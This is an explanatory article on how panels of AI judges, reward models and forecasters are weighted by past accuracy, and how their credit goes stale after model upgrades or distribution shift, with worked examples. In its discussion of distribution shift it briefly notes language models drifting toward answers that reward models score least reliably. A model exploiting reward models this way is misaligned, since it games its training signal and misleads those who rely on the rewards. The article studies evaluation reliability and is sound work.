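# Stale credit and time decay when AI judges and forecasters are weighted by past accuracy

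## How panels weight their members by past accuracy

A panel is a group of judges, models or forecasters whose outputs are combined into one. The simplest methods, such as a plain average, a median or a majority vote, treat all members alike. Many panels instead give more weight to members with better track records. A member's track record is a list of its past outputs, each checked against an outcome or a trusted label. The part of a member's weight that comes from its track record is its credit.

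This works as long as members stay about as good as they were. If a company swaps the model behind a judge, or the questions get harder, the member can keep weight from old successes that it no longer deserves, which is called stale credit. Statisticians, machine-learning theorists and designers of reputation systems have all encountered versions of this problem. It matters for AI because many panels now use language models as graders, debaters and forecasters, and developers keep replacing those models.

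### Four kinds of panel

An LLM jury is a group of large language models (LLMs) that each grade the same answer from another model. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found across six datasets that a jury of smaller models from different families graded better than one large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used a jury because it needed more than 10,000 grades, too many for a panel of doctors. Ten models diagnosed 300 patients, and each diagnosis needed four scores. Three frontier models graded everything blind. The researchers averaged the three models' scores and later calibrated the average on 300 scores from human experts.

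There are good reasons to weight judges unequally. Taking the mean assumes that all judges are equally reliable, as *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that a single corrupted judge can move a plain average arbitrarily far from the truth. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that if judges differ in reliability and the analyst ignores it, more data can make a ranking more confidently wrong, because the error bars shrink around a biased estimate.

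Reward models form panels too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to predict those preferences, and training pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted reward. Any single reward model has errors that training can exploit, so developers often use an ensemble. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the usual ways to merge the scores: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus some multiple of the variance. None of these methods uses the models' past accuracy. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of image inpainting, tried weights that grow with each reward model's measured performance. These weights changed the results considerably, but the researchers called the schemes overly simple and warned that they might make the exploitation worse.

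In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a rule then determines the final answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field up to July 2025. Of the 97 systems with a formal rule for determining the final answer, 46.4% used a majority vote and only 5.2% used a weighted one, with weights usually based on stated confidence or consistency across rounds. About 95% of all the systems surveyed kept no memory beyond the current debate, so they could not build a track record. Newer designs do keep such a memory. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives each debater a memory of past debates and uses it to set how much weight the debater gives its peers.

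Forecasting crowds have tracked their members' accuracy the longest. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes a Community Prediction, which is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. It has also computed a separate Metaculus Prediction, which it describes as weighted by past performance. The forecasters can also be programs. In a tournament that Metaculus ran in early 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. For a match against ten professional forecasters, the organisers picked the bots that had scored best on the questions the professionals did not answer, and took the median of their forecasts. This is the crudest form of weighting, in which the chosen bots get a weight of one and the rest get zero. The bot team lost by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Larger teams, which included weaker bots, did clearly worse.

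### Scoring a track record

A panel can easily score yes-or-no verdicts by the share that turned out correct. To score probabilities, it needs a scoring rule, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as a function that takes a prediction and an outcome and returns a number.

The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A member's Brier score is the average over its cases, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline for judging whether a forecaster knows anything.

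The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Work on AI judges usually uses the negative of this score, called log loss or negative log-likelihood, so that lower is again better. The forecast of 0.8 then has a log loss of 0.22 if right and 1.61 if wrong. The Brier score and log loss differ most when a confident forecast is wrong. If a forecaster gives 0.99 to something that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.98, just under the maximum of 1, but the log loss is 4.6. If the forecaster gives it a probability of 1, the log loss is infinite. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

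### Pooling probabilities

Panels combine verdicts by weighted vote, adding up the weights of the members on each side and choosing the side with the higher total. There are two standard methods for combining probabilities.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. With weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to one, the panel's forecast is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …. Log-odds pooling converts each probability to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), takes the weighted sum, and converts the result back into a probability. If two members with equal weight give 0.99 and 0.5, linear pooling gives 0.745. Log-odds pooling gives 0.91, because the log-odds of 0.99 and 0.5 are about 4.6 and 0, and their average of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 0.91.

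The weights in a log-odds pool don't have to sum to one. If members hold different evidence, their average is too close to 0.5, and weights that sum to more than one move it closer to 0 or 1. Forecasters call this extremising. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, discusses a version that multiplies the average log-odds by √3, or about 1.73. If two members both forecast 0.7, the panel's forecast is then 0.81.

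### From records to weights

**Inverse Brier score** weighting gives each member a weight proportional to one over its Brier score. Three forecasters with scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20 get weights of 10, 5 and 5, or 50%, 25% and 25% after dividing by the total. If they now forecast 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the weighted linear pool gives 0.725, compared with 0.667 for a plain average. The method comes from a result about forecasts of quantities. If the members' errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are proportional to the inverse of each member's error variance. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) traces this result to Bates and Granger in 1969. For yes-or-no events, inverse Brier weighting is only a rule of thumb. All members miss the same surprises, so their errors are never really uncorrelated.

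**Log-odds weights.** For judges who vote yes or no there is an exact answer, due to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982. A judge who is right with probability p should get the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and judges err independently of one another and equally often in both directions, then a yes from a judge with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no. These ratios multiply across judges, so their logarithms add, and the side with the greater total weight is the more probable answer. Judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker judges have a combined weight of 2.23, so they outvote the best judge if both disagree with it, but the probability that they are right is only 51%. A judge at 50% gets a weight of zero. One at 30% gets −0.85, so its vote counts for the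 opposite side. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) notes that the rule becomes a simple majority vote if all judges are equally accurate.

The theorem assumes that votes are independent and that p is known, but these conditions rarely hold. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine LLM judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Accuracy weights and a related statistical method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, even when the researchers computed them from the correct answers. In practice, p is an estimate from a finite record, a problem that the original theorem left open and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) addresses.

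**Hedge.** Online learning, the branch of machine learning that handles cases one at a time as they arrive, offers a rule that needs no assumption about how the members err. It keeps a running total of each member's losses and sets

w proportional to exp(−h × cumulative loss),

where h, the learning rate, governs how sharply the weights react. Each new loss simply multiplies the member's old weight by exp(−h × loss). Its appeal is a mathematical guarantee about total loss, which holds for any sequence of cases. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* (2026) uses the same exponential form to combine forecasting models.

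Hedge uses each forecaster's total loss, while the inverse Brier rule uses the average, so the difference between the two rules' weights grows with the length of the record. The three forecasters from before have average Brier scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20. After 50 questions their cumulative losses are 5, 10 and 10, and Hedge with h set to 0.5 gives the best forecaster 86% of the weight. After 200 questions the losses are 20, 40 and 40, and the best forecaster gets more than 99.9%. Under the inverse Brier rule, its share is 50% both times.

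**Regression.** The last method finds the weights that would have worked best on past questions, instead of setting them by formula. Alur and colleagues used 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where traders' prices serve as probabilities, to find the mix of their AI forecaster and the market price with the lowest Brier score. The best mix was about one third AI and two thirds market, so an AI forecast of 0.60 and a market price of 0.80 would give 0.73. The AI alone scored 0.126, the market 0.111, and the mix 0.106 on questions held out from the fit, so including the weaker forecaster still improved accuracy. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, fit weights in a similar way to pairs of LLM forecasters, for both linear and log-odds pools, without requiring the weights to sum to one. Regression can account for overlap between members, which the other rules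 ignore. It can also fit noise more easily, which is part of why equal weights are so hard to beat in practice.

Some newer systems rate each member by its record on cases like the present one. In the debate system of Jin and colleagues, a peer's confidence score is the share of its answers in retrieved past debates that were correct, with each answer weighted by its similarity to what the peer is saying now. For example, if three retrieved answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first and third were correct, the score is (0.9 + 0.5)/2.0 = 0.7. The prompt that the other debaters read labels any score above 0.55 as high confidence. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a similar approach for a jury, in which a trained model predicts each judge's reliability on the case at hand and the judges are weighted in proportion to those predictions.

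### A current example: judges with a Beta distribution

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, builds an aggregator that puts several of these pieces together. It handles the problem of unknown accuracy by describing what is known about each judge with a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible accuracies from 0 to 1 that gets narrower as evidence comes in. A judge that gave n verdicts on labelled calibration cases, c of them correct, gets the distribution Beta(c + 1, n − c + 1). Its vote then has the weight

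ln((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)),

which is the log-odds weight with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added to the record. The additions matter for short records. A judge that was right on 19 of 20 cases gets 2.30, while one that was right on 950 of 1,000 gets 2.93, although both were right 95% of the time. A judge with no record gets ln(1/1) = 0.

Li tested the aggregator on four benchmarks of paired answers where the better answer is known. On one of them, JudgeBench, with 38 judges and 350 pairs, the Beta-based rule was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a majority vote. But its log loss was worse, at 1.22 compared with 0.57. This is probably because the rule treats overlapping judges as independent, so it counts the same evidence several times and produces probabilities that are far too confident. An extra calibration step, which Li fits on the labelled cases, corrects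 this and lowers the loss to 0.016, slightly better than the 0.023 that a majority vote reaches with the same step.

The weight depends only on c and n, so every calibration verdict counts the same whatever its age. A judge with 90 correct verdicts out of 100 has a weight of ln(91/11) = 2.11, whether its ten errors are scattered through the record or all fall in the last ten cases. The same is true of the other rules in their basic forms, since shuffling the record would not change the average Brier score, the cumulative loss in Hedge or the result of an ordinary regression.

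### The premise that the past represents the present

All these methods apply measurements from old cases to a new one, which is sound only if past accuracy is a good estimate of accuracy on the next case. Authors seldom argue that it is. *Generalized Gibbs Ensemble Weighting for Forecast Combination* defines its task as estimating weights from historical errors and applying them to future forecasts, but does not defend the assumption. Metaculus tells its users that prediction "is a talent that persists over time", which is plausible for people but less obviously true of a bot whose owner can change the model at any time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, observe that reputation systems, from online marketplaces to the new registries for AI agents, commonly infer future reliability from past behaviour. They doubt that this inference holds for agents that meet new tasks and can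 change how they act.

The usual experiments can't settle how well a weight holds up over time, because they ignore the order of the data. Li splits each benchmark at random into a calibration half and an evaluation half, and repeats this 100 times. Peng and colleagues also split at random, although their forecasts run from July 2024 to June 2026, so a weight tested on a question from early 2025 may be based partly on questions from 2026. Random splits are a fair way to compare aggregation rules under stable conditions, but they make the past resemble the present by construction.

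The premise that past accuracy predicts future accuracy can fail under distribution shift, which is a change over time in the cases, the members, or the standard of correctness. A jury whose weights were set on school mathematics may move on to legal questions, a company may update one of the judges, or the people who write the labels may stop treating longer answers as better. Some shift is unavoidable in training from human feedback, because the reward models must score a language model that changes during training. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that the language model can drift toward the answers on which the reward models are least reliable.

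Alur and colleagues show the effect of changing only the cases. Their regression gave the AI forecaster a weight of 0.33 on the harder set of market questions and 0.87 on an easier set, though the easier set was small and the uncertainty range for 0.87 runs from 0.42 to 1. They also fitted a correction for underconfidence, which pushes probabilities away from 0.5. Fitting it on questions from the same benchmark improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1071. Fitting it on a different collection of questions improved the score only to 0.1104, worse than the 0.1076 from a constant taken from earlier theory without any fitting.

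Online learning measures how much a weighting rule loses under such changes by its regret, which is its extra loss relative to a chosen comparator. Suppose a panel makes 180 errors on 1,000 cases, and its best single member, picked in hindsight, would have made 150. The panel's regret against that member is 30. But suppose that member made 40 of its errors in the first half and 110 in the second, while another member made 50 in the second half. Switching from the first member to the other at the midpoint would have produced 90 errors, so the panel's regret against that comparator is 90.

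## What stale credit is and how long it lasts

Suppose three judges vote on yes-or-no cases. Judge A was right on 950 of its first 1,000 cases, while B and C are each right 75% of the time. The company behind A then replaces the model, and the new A is right only 60% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, A's record gives it a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94. Its present accuracy would give it ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. The difference of about 2.5 is A's stale credit.

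A member's stale credit is the weight it gets from its track record minus the weight it would get from its present accuracy under the same rule. It can be negative, as when a developer has fixed a bad judge but the judge still has its old, low weight. A panel can't observe present accuracy directly, so it has to estimate it from recent cases, and just after a member changes, very few cases reflect the change.

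### Why credit goes stale

The simplest cause of stale credit is a change in the panel member. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, but better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific comment on each proposal, so a reader of the comments might not have noticed that the scores had become nearly useless. But on 48 code-review items, the new Mistral could still tell good from bad. A panel that carried over the old version's record would have badly misjudged the new version on proposals, but much less so on code. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that upgrading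 a judge doesn't reliably improve it.

A judge's record can also go stale because the cases change, even if the judge stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well LLM judges mark other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large was 69% accurate when the answers came from Qwen 2.5 7B and 55% accurate when they came from Gemma 3 12B, counting correct and incorrect answers equally. The log-odds weights for those accuracies are 0.80 and 0.19, so a record earned on Qwen's answers would give the judge about four times the weight it should have on Gemma's. On maths questions the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

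A judge's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers it sees. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that researchers build calibration sets to study a judge's errors, so the mix there can differ from the mix in real use. Suppose a judge correctly marks 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If 90% of the answers are right, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If only half are right, its overall accuracy falls to 77.5%, although its accuracy on each kind of answer hasn't changed.

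The standard of correctness can change too. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) give the example of a change in tax law, after which a taxpayer who was compliant may no longer be, even though nothing about the taxpayer has changed. They write X for the features of a case and Y for its correct label. A change in the cases is a change in P(X), and a change in the standard is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the features. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) adds "criterion drift", in which the designers of a learning system change how they score errors, and argues that this affects the system in the same way as a change in the labels.

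For an AI panel, the standard changes when a company rewrites its labelling guidelines, which affects every member at once. If the new guidelines reverse the correct label on a random fifth of cases, A's accuracy falls from 95% to 77%, and B's from 75% to 65%. Re-marking the old verdicts under the new guidelines can sometimes correct this kind of stale credit before new cases arrive.

In practice these causes overlap. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) defines judge drift as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human policy when the stream of cases changes. It lists changes in user behaviour, an application's policies and the mix of cases as possible causes.

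Finally, a member can have too much weight relative to the others without getting any worse, because the others have improved. Suppose A stays at 95%, and new versions of B and C are right 90% of the time instead of 75%. A majority vote would now be right 98.1% of the time. But if B and C each have 1,000 old cases at 75%, their combined weight stays below A's for about 730 more cases, and until then the panel follows A and is right 95% of the time. A's own weight is correct throughout, but B and C have negative stale credit because their old records keep their weights too low. Zhang and Yang's tests found improvements of this sort. The gap between the scores of clean and flawed proposals grew from 1.88 to 3.17 standard deviations with the new Qwen, and from 1.00 to 3.92 with the new Gemma, though there were only 12 proposals of each kind.

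### Luck, short records and old forecasts

A member may do worse after a good run because the run was lucky, not because the member has changed. Among 50 judges who are all right 90% of the time, about three will get at least 95 of their first 100 cases right. Those three will probably do worse on the next 100, which is regression to the mean.

Luck can largely determine who wins even a fairly long contest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 forecasters of varying skill who answered the same 100 questions. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in skill, and the best forecaster never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the true probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. Among the many who were somewhat off, a few were off in the direction that happened to raise their scores. This result depends on some forecasters being close to perfect. When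 Aldous made everyone less accurate, the winner was more often one of the best. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that on questions with even odds, a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

Still, good records aren't all luck. In a series of US government tournaments, one team's organisers put each year's top performers into elite groups of "superforecasters". According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, these forecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, although working in elite groups may have helped. About 70% kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That figure alone can't show how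 many of the other 30% had been lucky and how many had got worse at forecasting.

The remedy depends on whether the record was lucky or the credit is stale. The old cases behind a lucky record are still good evidence, and the panel needs more like them. If the credit is stale, the panel should rely less on the old cases because they are misleading.

A short record can give a judge or forecaster too much or too little credit, even if nothing ever changes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) suggest that reliable scores for forecasters may take 100 or more resolved questions. For judges, *Consistency of weighted majority votes* gives a formula for how long a record has to be. For 95% confidence that the estimated weights of A, B and C are all within 0.5 of the true ones, the formula requires about 9,800 cases for a judge with A's original accuracy and about 2,000 for one like B. That is a worst-case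 guarantee, and a standard approximation gives only about 320 cases for A alone. Accurate judges need longer records because their weight depends heavily on their error rate, and they make few errors to count.

An old forecast on an open question is a different problem from stale credit. If someone gave a candidate a 70% chance in March and hasn't updated by October, the forecast leaves out seven months of news, but the forecaster may be as skilled as ever. Metaculus' median favours recent forecasts, which helps with this problem but not with a forecaster who updates every day and whose skill has declined.

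### The three-judge panel after A's fall

While A is still accurate, the panel should follow it. B and C have weights of ln 3 = 1.10 each, or 2.20 together, so A, with a weight of 2.94, outvotes them even when they agree. If the judges err independently, the panel is right 95% of the time, compared with 91.9% for a majority vote.

*Beyond Majority Voting* gives the general condition under which one member outweighs all the others combined. For two other judges at 75%, it comes to

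0.75² / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.90.

This is also the probability that B and C are right when they agree, so A should overrule them only if it is right more than 90% of the time.

Once A has judged n cases after the fall, its recorded accuracy is on average (950 + 0.6n)/(1,000 + n), which drops to 90% when n is about 167. Chance would typically move that point by around 20 cases in either direction. Until then, the panel follows A alone and is right 60% of the time.

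A majority vote would do much better, with 78.75% accuracy. B and C are both right in 56.25% of cases. In another 37.5%, exactly one of them is right, and A agrees with that one 60% of the time, which adds 22.5 percentage points. Over those 167 cases, the panel also does worse than B or C would alone.

The table shows A's record after its accuracy fell. The last column gives the probability, calculated from the recorded accuracies, that A is right when it disagrees with both B and C.

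| Cases since the fall | A's recorded accuracy | A's weight | Who wins if A disagrees with B and C | Calculated chance that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.94 | A | 68% |
| 167 | 90% | 2.20 | tie | 50% |
| 500 | 83% | 1.61 | B and C | 36% |
| 1,333 | 75% | 1.10 | B and C | 25% |
| 5,000 | 66% | 0.66 | B and C | 18% |
| Correct values | 60% | 0.41 | B and C | 14% |

After case 167, B and C win whenever they agree, and A only breaks ties between them. This is the same as a majority vote, which the correct weights would also produce, so the panel's verdicts are now as good as they can be, even though about 70% of A's stale credit remains. A continues to outweigh B until about case 1,333, and its recorded accuracy doesn't get within one percentage point of its true accuracy until about case 34,000.

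So a wrong weight harms a yes-or-no vote only while it changes the verdict. Any weight for A between 0 and 2.20 gives the same results in this panel. If A's accuracy had fallen only to 92%, its weight would still have been wrong, but the error would have done no harm because following A would still have been the best policy.

How long the harm lasts depends on who else is on the panel. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that when a panel has two judges, both better than chance, a log-odds vote is right exactly as often as the better judge, because the judge with the higher weight always wins. If C left the panel, A would overrule B until A's record fell to 75%. The harm would then last 1,333 cases instead of 167, and over those cases the panel would be right 60% of the time, compared with 75% for B alone.

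The assumption of independent errors, which LLM judges rarely meet, favours B and C. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) models a panel of judges with correlated errors. If each judge is right 75% of the time and the correlation behind their errors is 0.5, even a panel of unlimited size would be wrong about 17% of the time. With independent errors, the panel's error rate would fall to zero as more judges were added.

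In the extreme case, B and C always make the same mistakes, so they would be right 75% of the time when they agree, rather than 90%. Following A after its fall would then lower accuracy by 15 percentage points instead of 18.75. But the log-odds rule would then let B and C overrule A too early, as soon as A's record dropped below 90%, when A should prevail until its record drops to 75%.

### Why averaged probabilities keep suffering

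A vote has only two possible results, so small errors in the weights usually don't change the outcome. When a panel averages probabilities, every error in the weights moves the forecast a little, unless the members agree.

If the true probability of an event is p and the panel forecasts q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Aldous calls the first term irreducible randomness, since no forecaster can avoid it. The second term is the penalty for being wrong about the probability. As MacKay points out, this penalty is small for small errors, and a forecast that is off by 0.10 adds only 0.01 to the expected score, but it is zero only when q equals p.

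Now suppose the panel gives A a weight of w and the other members' average a weight of 1 − w. If w* is the weight that gives the lowest expected Brier score, any other weight adds

(w − w*)² × (the average squared difference between A's forecast and the others').

For example, if A has 60% of the weight when the best share would be 20%, and A typically differs from the others by 0.3, the extra Brier loss is 0.4² × 0.3² = 0.0144. That is nearly three times the 0.005 improvement Alur and colleagues got over a market price alone by adding an AI forecaster to it. When A's share falls to 40%, the extra loss is 0.0036, and at 30% it is 0.0009. The loss shrinks quickly, but it doesn't end at a definite point as it does in a vote.

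The same thing happens if the three-judge panel has to report a probability as well as a verdict. At case 500, it gives the right verdict when A disagrees with B and C, but it reports a 36% chance that A is right, when the true figure is 14%. If people use that number to decide which verdicts to check, they will spend time on cases that are fairly safe.

### Longer records mean longer delays

The delay in the three-judge example follows a simple formula. If a member was right at rate p over N old cases, and is now right at the lower rate q, its recorded accuracy falls to a threshold t after

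n = N(p − t)/(t − q)

new cases, provided t lies between p and q. For A, this is 1,000 × 0.05/0.30, or 167. The delay is proportional to N. With only 100 old cases, A would have kept control for 17 more, and with 10,000 old cases it would have kept control for 1,667. If the panel gets 100 labelled cases a week, those delays are just over a day and about four months. The panel is therefore slowest to react to the members it has the most evidence about. Forgetting factors, which repeatedly shrink the weight of old evidence, limit the delay by limiting how large N can effectively become.

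A smaller fall in accuracy takes longer to show up. If A had fallen to 80% instead of 60%, it would have kept control for 500 cases, but the panel would have lost fewer verdicts per case, since it would have been right 80% of the time when a majority vote would have been right 86.25% of the time. The total would be about 31 lost verdicts either way, because A began with 50 more correct verdicts than a 90% record requires. A bigger fall loses more verdicts per case but uses up that surplus in fewer cases.

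Following A through its first 1,000 cases would also have gained the panel 31 correct verdicts over a majority vote. So when A's overall record reaches 90%, following it from the beginning has been neither better nor worse than taking a majority vote. But if the 1,000 cases were only a calibration test, the panel never used A's good verdicts, and no earlier gain offsets the 31 errors.

How long A keeps control also depends heavily on the weighting rule. If the panel used inverse Brier weights and treated each verdict as a forecast of 0 or 1, A would keep control until its record fell to 87.5%, which takes about 273 cases. Under Hedge with a learning rate of 0.5, A would keep control for roughly 1,324 cases. Hedge compares total errors, and A starts with 50 while B and C have 250 each. After A's accuracy falls, A makes 0.40 errors per case and B and C each make 0.25, so A's lead of 200 shrinks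 by only 0.15 per case. A outvotes the other two until its lead is down to about 1.4 errors. By then the panel has made about 248 more errors than a majority vote would have made over the same cases.

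## How quickly the records of AI judges and forecasters go out of date

How fast a panel should discount old evidence depends on how fast that evidence loses its value. The natural measure is a half-life, the number of cases or months after which half of a panel member's credit has gone stale. Estimating it requires scoring the same members many times over a long period, against the same standard. Most researchers have instead compared scores at two points, before and after a change. This can show how much credit a single change destroys, but not how often changes happen.

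### When the cases change

AI judges often have to grade answers from models that didn't exist when the judges were trained. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how this affects the judges' accuracy. They trained three open-weight models with each of three common methods to make nine judges. In each test, a judge saw an olympiad-level maths problem and two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Among the models that wrote the answers, the older ones solved 17% to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42% to 50%, although all of them came out within a year of one another.

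All nine judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The table shows the judge with the biggest drop, which has 24 billion parameters.

| Judge's training | Score on older models' answers | Score on newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| On older models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| On newer models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

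Outdated training explains only part of the drop. The untrained model also scored 2.7 points lower on the newer answers, perhaps because a stronger model makes mistakes that are harder to spot. But training on newer answers raised the score on them from 65.2% to 71.1%, so the old training did hurt performance. Across the nine judges, this gain ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points. Judges trained on newer answers did fairly well on older ones.

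The subject matters too. On a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge, the drops were only 0.1 to 1.8 points.

If a panel treated these scores as accuracies, the log-odds weight of the judge in the table should fall from 0.92 to 0.63, a much smaller drop than judge A's fall from 2.94 to 0.41 in the three-judge example. The order of the nine judges also hardly changed. The same two judges stayed on top, and no judge moved by more than one place. A vote depends mostly on the judges' relative weights, so a panel of these judges would probably have lost little by keeping its old weights.

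New questions reduced accuracy more than new models did. The best judge scored 81.3% on new answers to problems from its training set and 71.1% on new problems of the same kind. The untrained model did about equally well on both sets, so the new problems weren't harder. A panel that weighted this judge by its record on familiar problems would overrate it from the first new problem. This drop happens all at once, so a half-life can't describe it. The drop on newer models' answers might continue with each generation, but two groups of models are too few to tell. The models also hadn't been trained against the judges, the way language models are trained against reward models.

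The best judges stayed the best in Singh and colleagues' maths tests, but Kleinkop and colleagues found a case where they didn't. They had a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, rate chatbot conversations from online shopping on a scale of 1 to 5, and measured how far its ratings were from people's. An automatic system occasionally revised the judge's prompt using the human ratings received so far. After conversation 214 of 500, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of conversations. The system revised the prompt at conversations 163 and 265, so the judge stayed the same for about 50 conversations on either side of the change.

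The table gives the average error for three ways of revising the prompt, in the streams that began with low-rated conversations. Each figure is the median of three streams.

| How the system revised the prompt | Error just before the change | Error just after | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the scoring rubric | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rewriting the instructions, then adding examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
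| Adding examples only | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Suppose a panel of the rubric judge and the examples-only judge weighted each by one over its past error. The rubric judge would enter the new period with 66% of the weight because of its better record. Weighting by error in the new period would give it only 47%, because it had become the less accurate of the two.

The reported improvements imply that the unrevised prompt's error fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.6 when the mix of conversations changed, so the new conversations weren't harder in general. The rubric had probably become too specialised to the old mix, though the experiment doesn't prove it. If so, a very good recent record can be a warning, because it may come from adapting closely to conditions that won't last.

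This experiment shows that a judge can lose its whole advantage immediately, even when the judge stays the same. It doesn't show how quickly that advantage would decay naturally, because the researchers chose the timing and size of the change. The recovery time also depended on their schedule for revising the prompt.

For forecasters, the cases change even while a question stays open. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten language models on 150 markets on Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events. Each model made forecasts at five points while a market was open, without seeing the price. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score 17% lower than the market's just after opening, but 83% higher just before closing. By then, all ten models were much less accurate than the market.

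If a panel combined Claude with the market price by inverse Brier weights, Claude should get 55% of the weight at the start of a market and 35% at the end. This can happen even if Claude's forecasts get no worse, because the price reflects more information as people trade. The age of the question therefore matters more here than the age of the record. A model that did well on new markets last week can already have too much weight on a market that closes tomorrow.

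### When the judge changes

An upgrade can suddenly change a judge's accuracy. In Zhang and Yang's tests on research proposals, the most dramatic change came with the upgrade from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave nearly every proposal the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced. But LLM judges can score the same proposal differently even without an upgrade, so Zhang and Yang also ran individual versions twice.

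The table compares four upgrades. The gap is the difference between the average scores of sound and flawed proposals, in standard deviations, and bigger is better. Turnover is the share of the top 30% that changed. The last column is for a rerun of the old version, or of the new version for GPT.

| Upgrade | Gap before and after | Turnover after the upgrade | Turnover on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
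| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% | 24% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 3.52 to 3.11 | 27% | 18% |

The old Mistral was so erratic that 38% of its top 30% changed when it scored the same proposals again. Zhang and Yang estimate that the upgrade itself added about 14 percentage points to the turnover, so the 59% figure greatly overstates how much credit the upgrade made stale. The gap is a better guide, and it fell from 0.73 to 0.24. But 0.73 was already the smallest gap of any old version, so a panel that weighted judges by their ability to spot flawed proposals would have given the old Mistral little credit even before the upgrade.

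Turnover also can't show whether the new judge is better than the old one. The Qwen and Gemma upgrades replaced more than a third of the top 30%, yet both widened the gap. In a fifth case, replacing a DeepSeek model with a more capable one from the same company also widened it. So in three of the five cases, the old judge's record would have given the new judge too little weight.

GPT-5.4 dates from 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from 23 April, seven weeks later. GPT-5.5 separated sound from flawed proposals almost as well as GPT-5.4, but it was stricter. If a research team accepted every proposal that scored at least 6, the two versions would disagree on 33% of 220 proposals. After the upgrade, a panel that used the judge to rank proposals could have relied on most of the judge's earlier record, but a panel that used it to accept or reject them would have had reason to check whether that record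 still applied.

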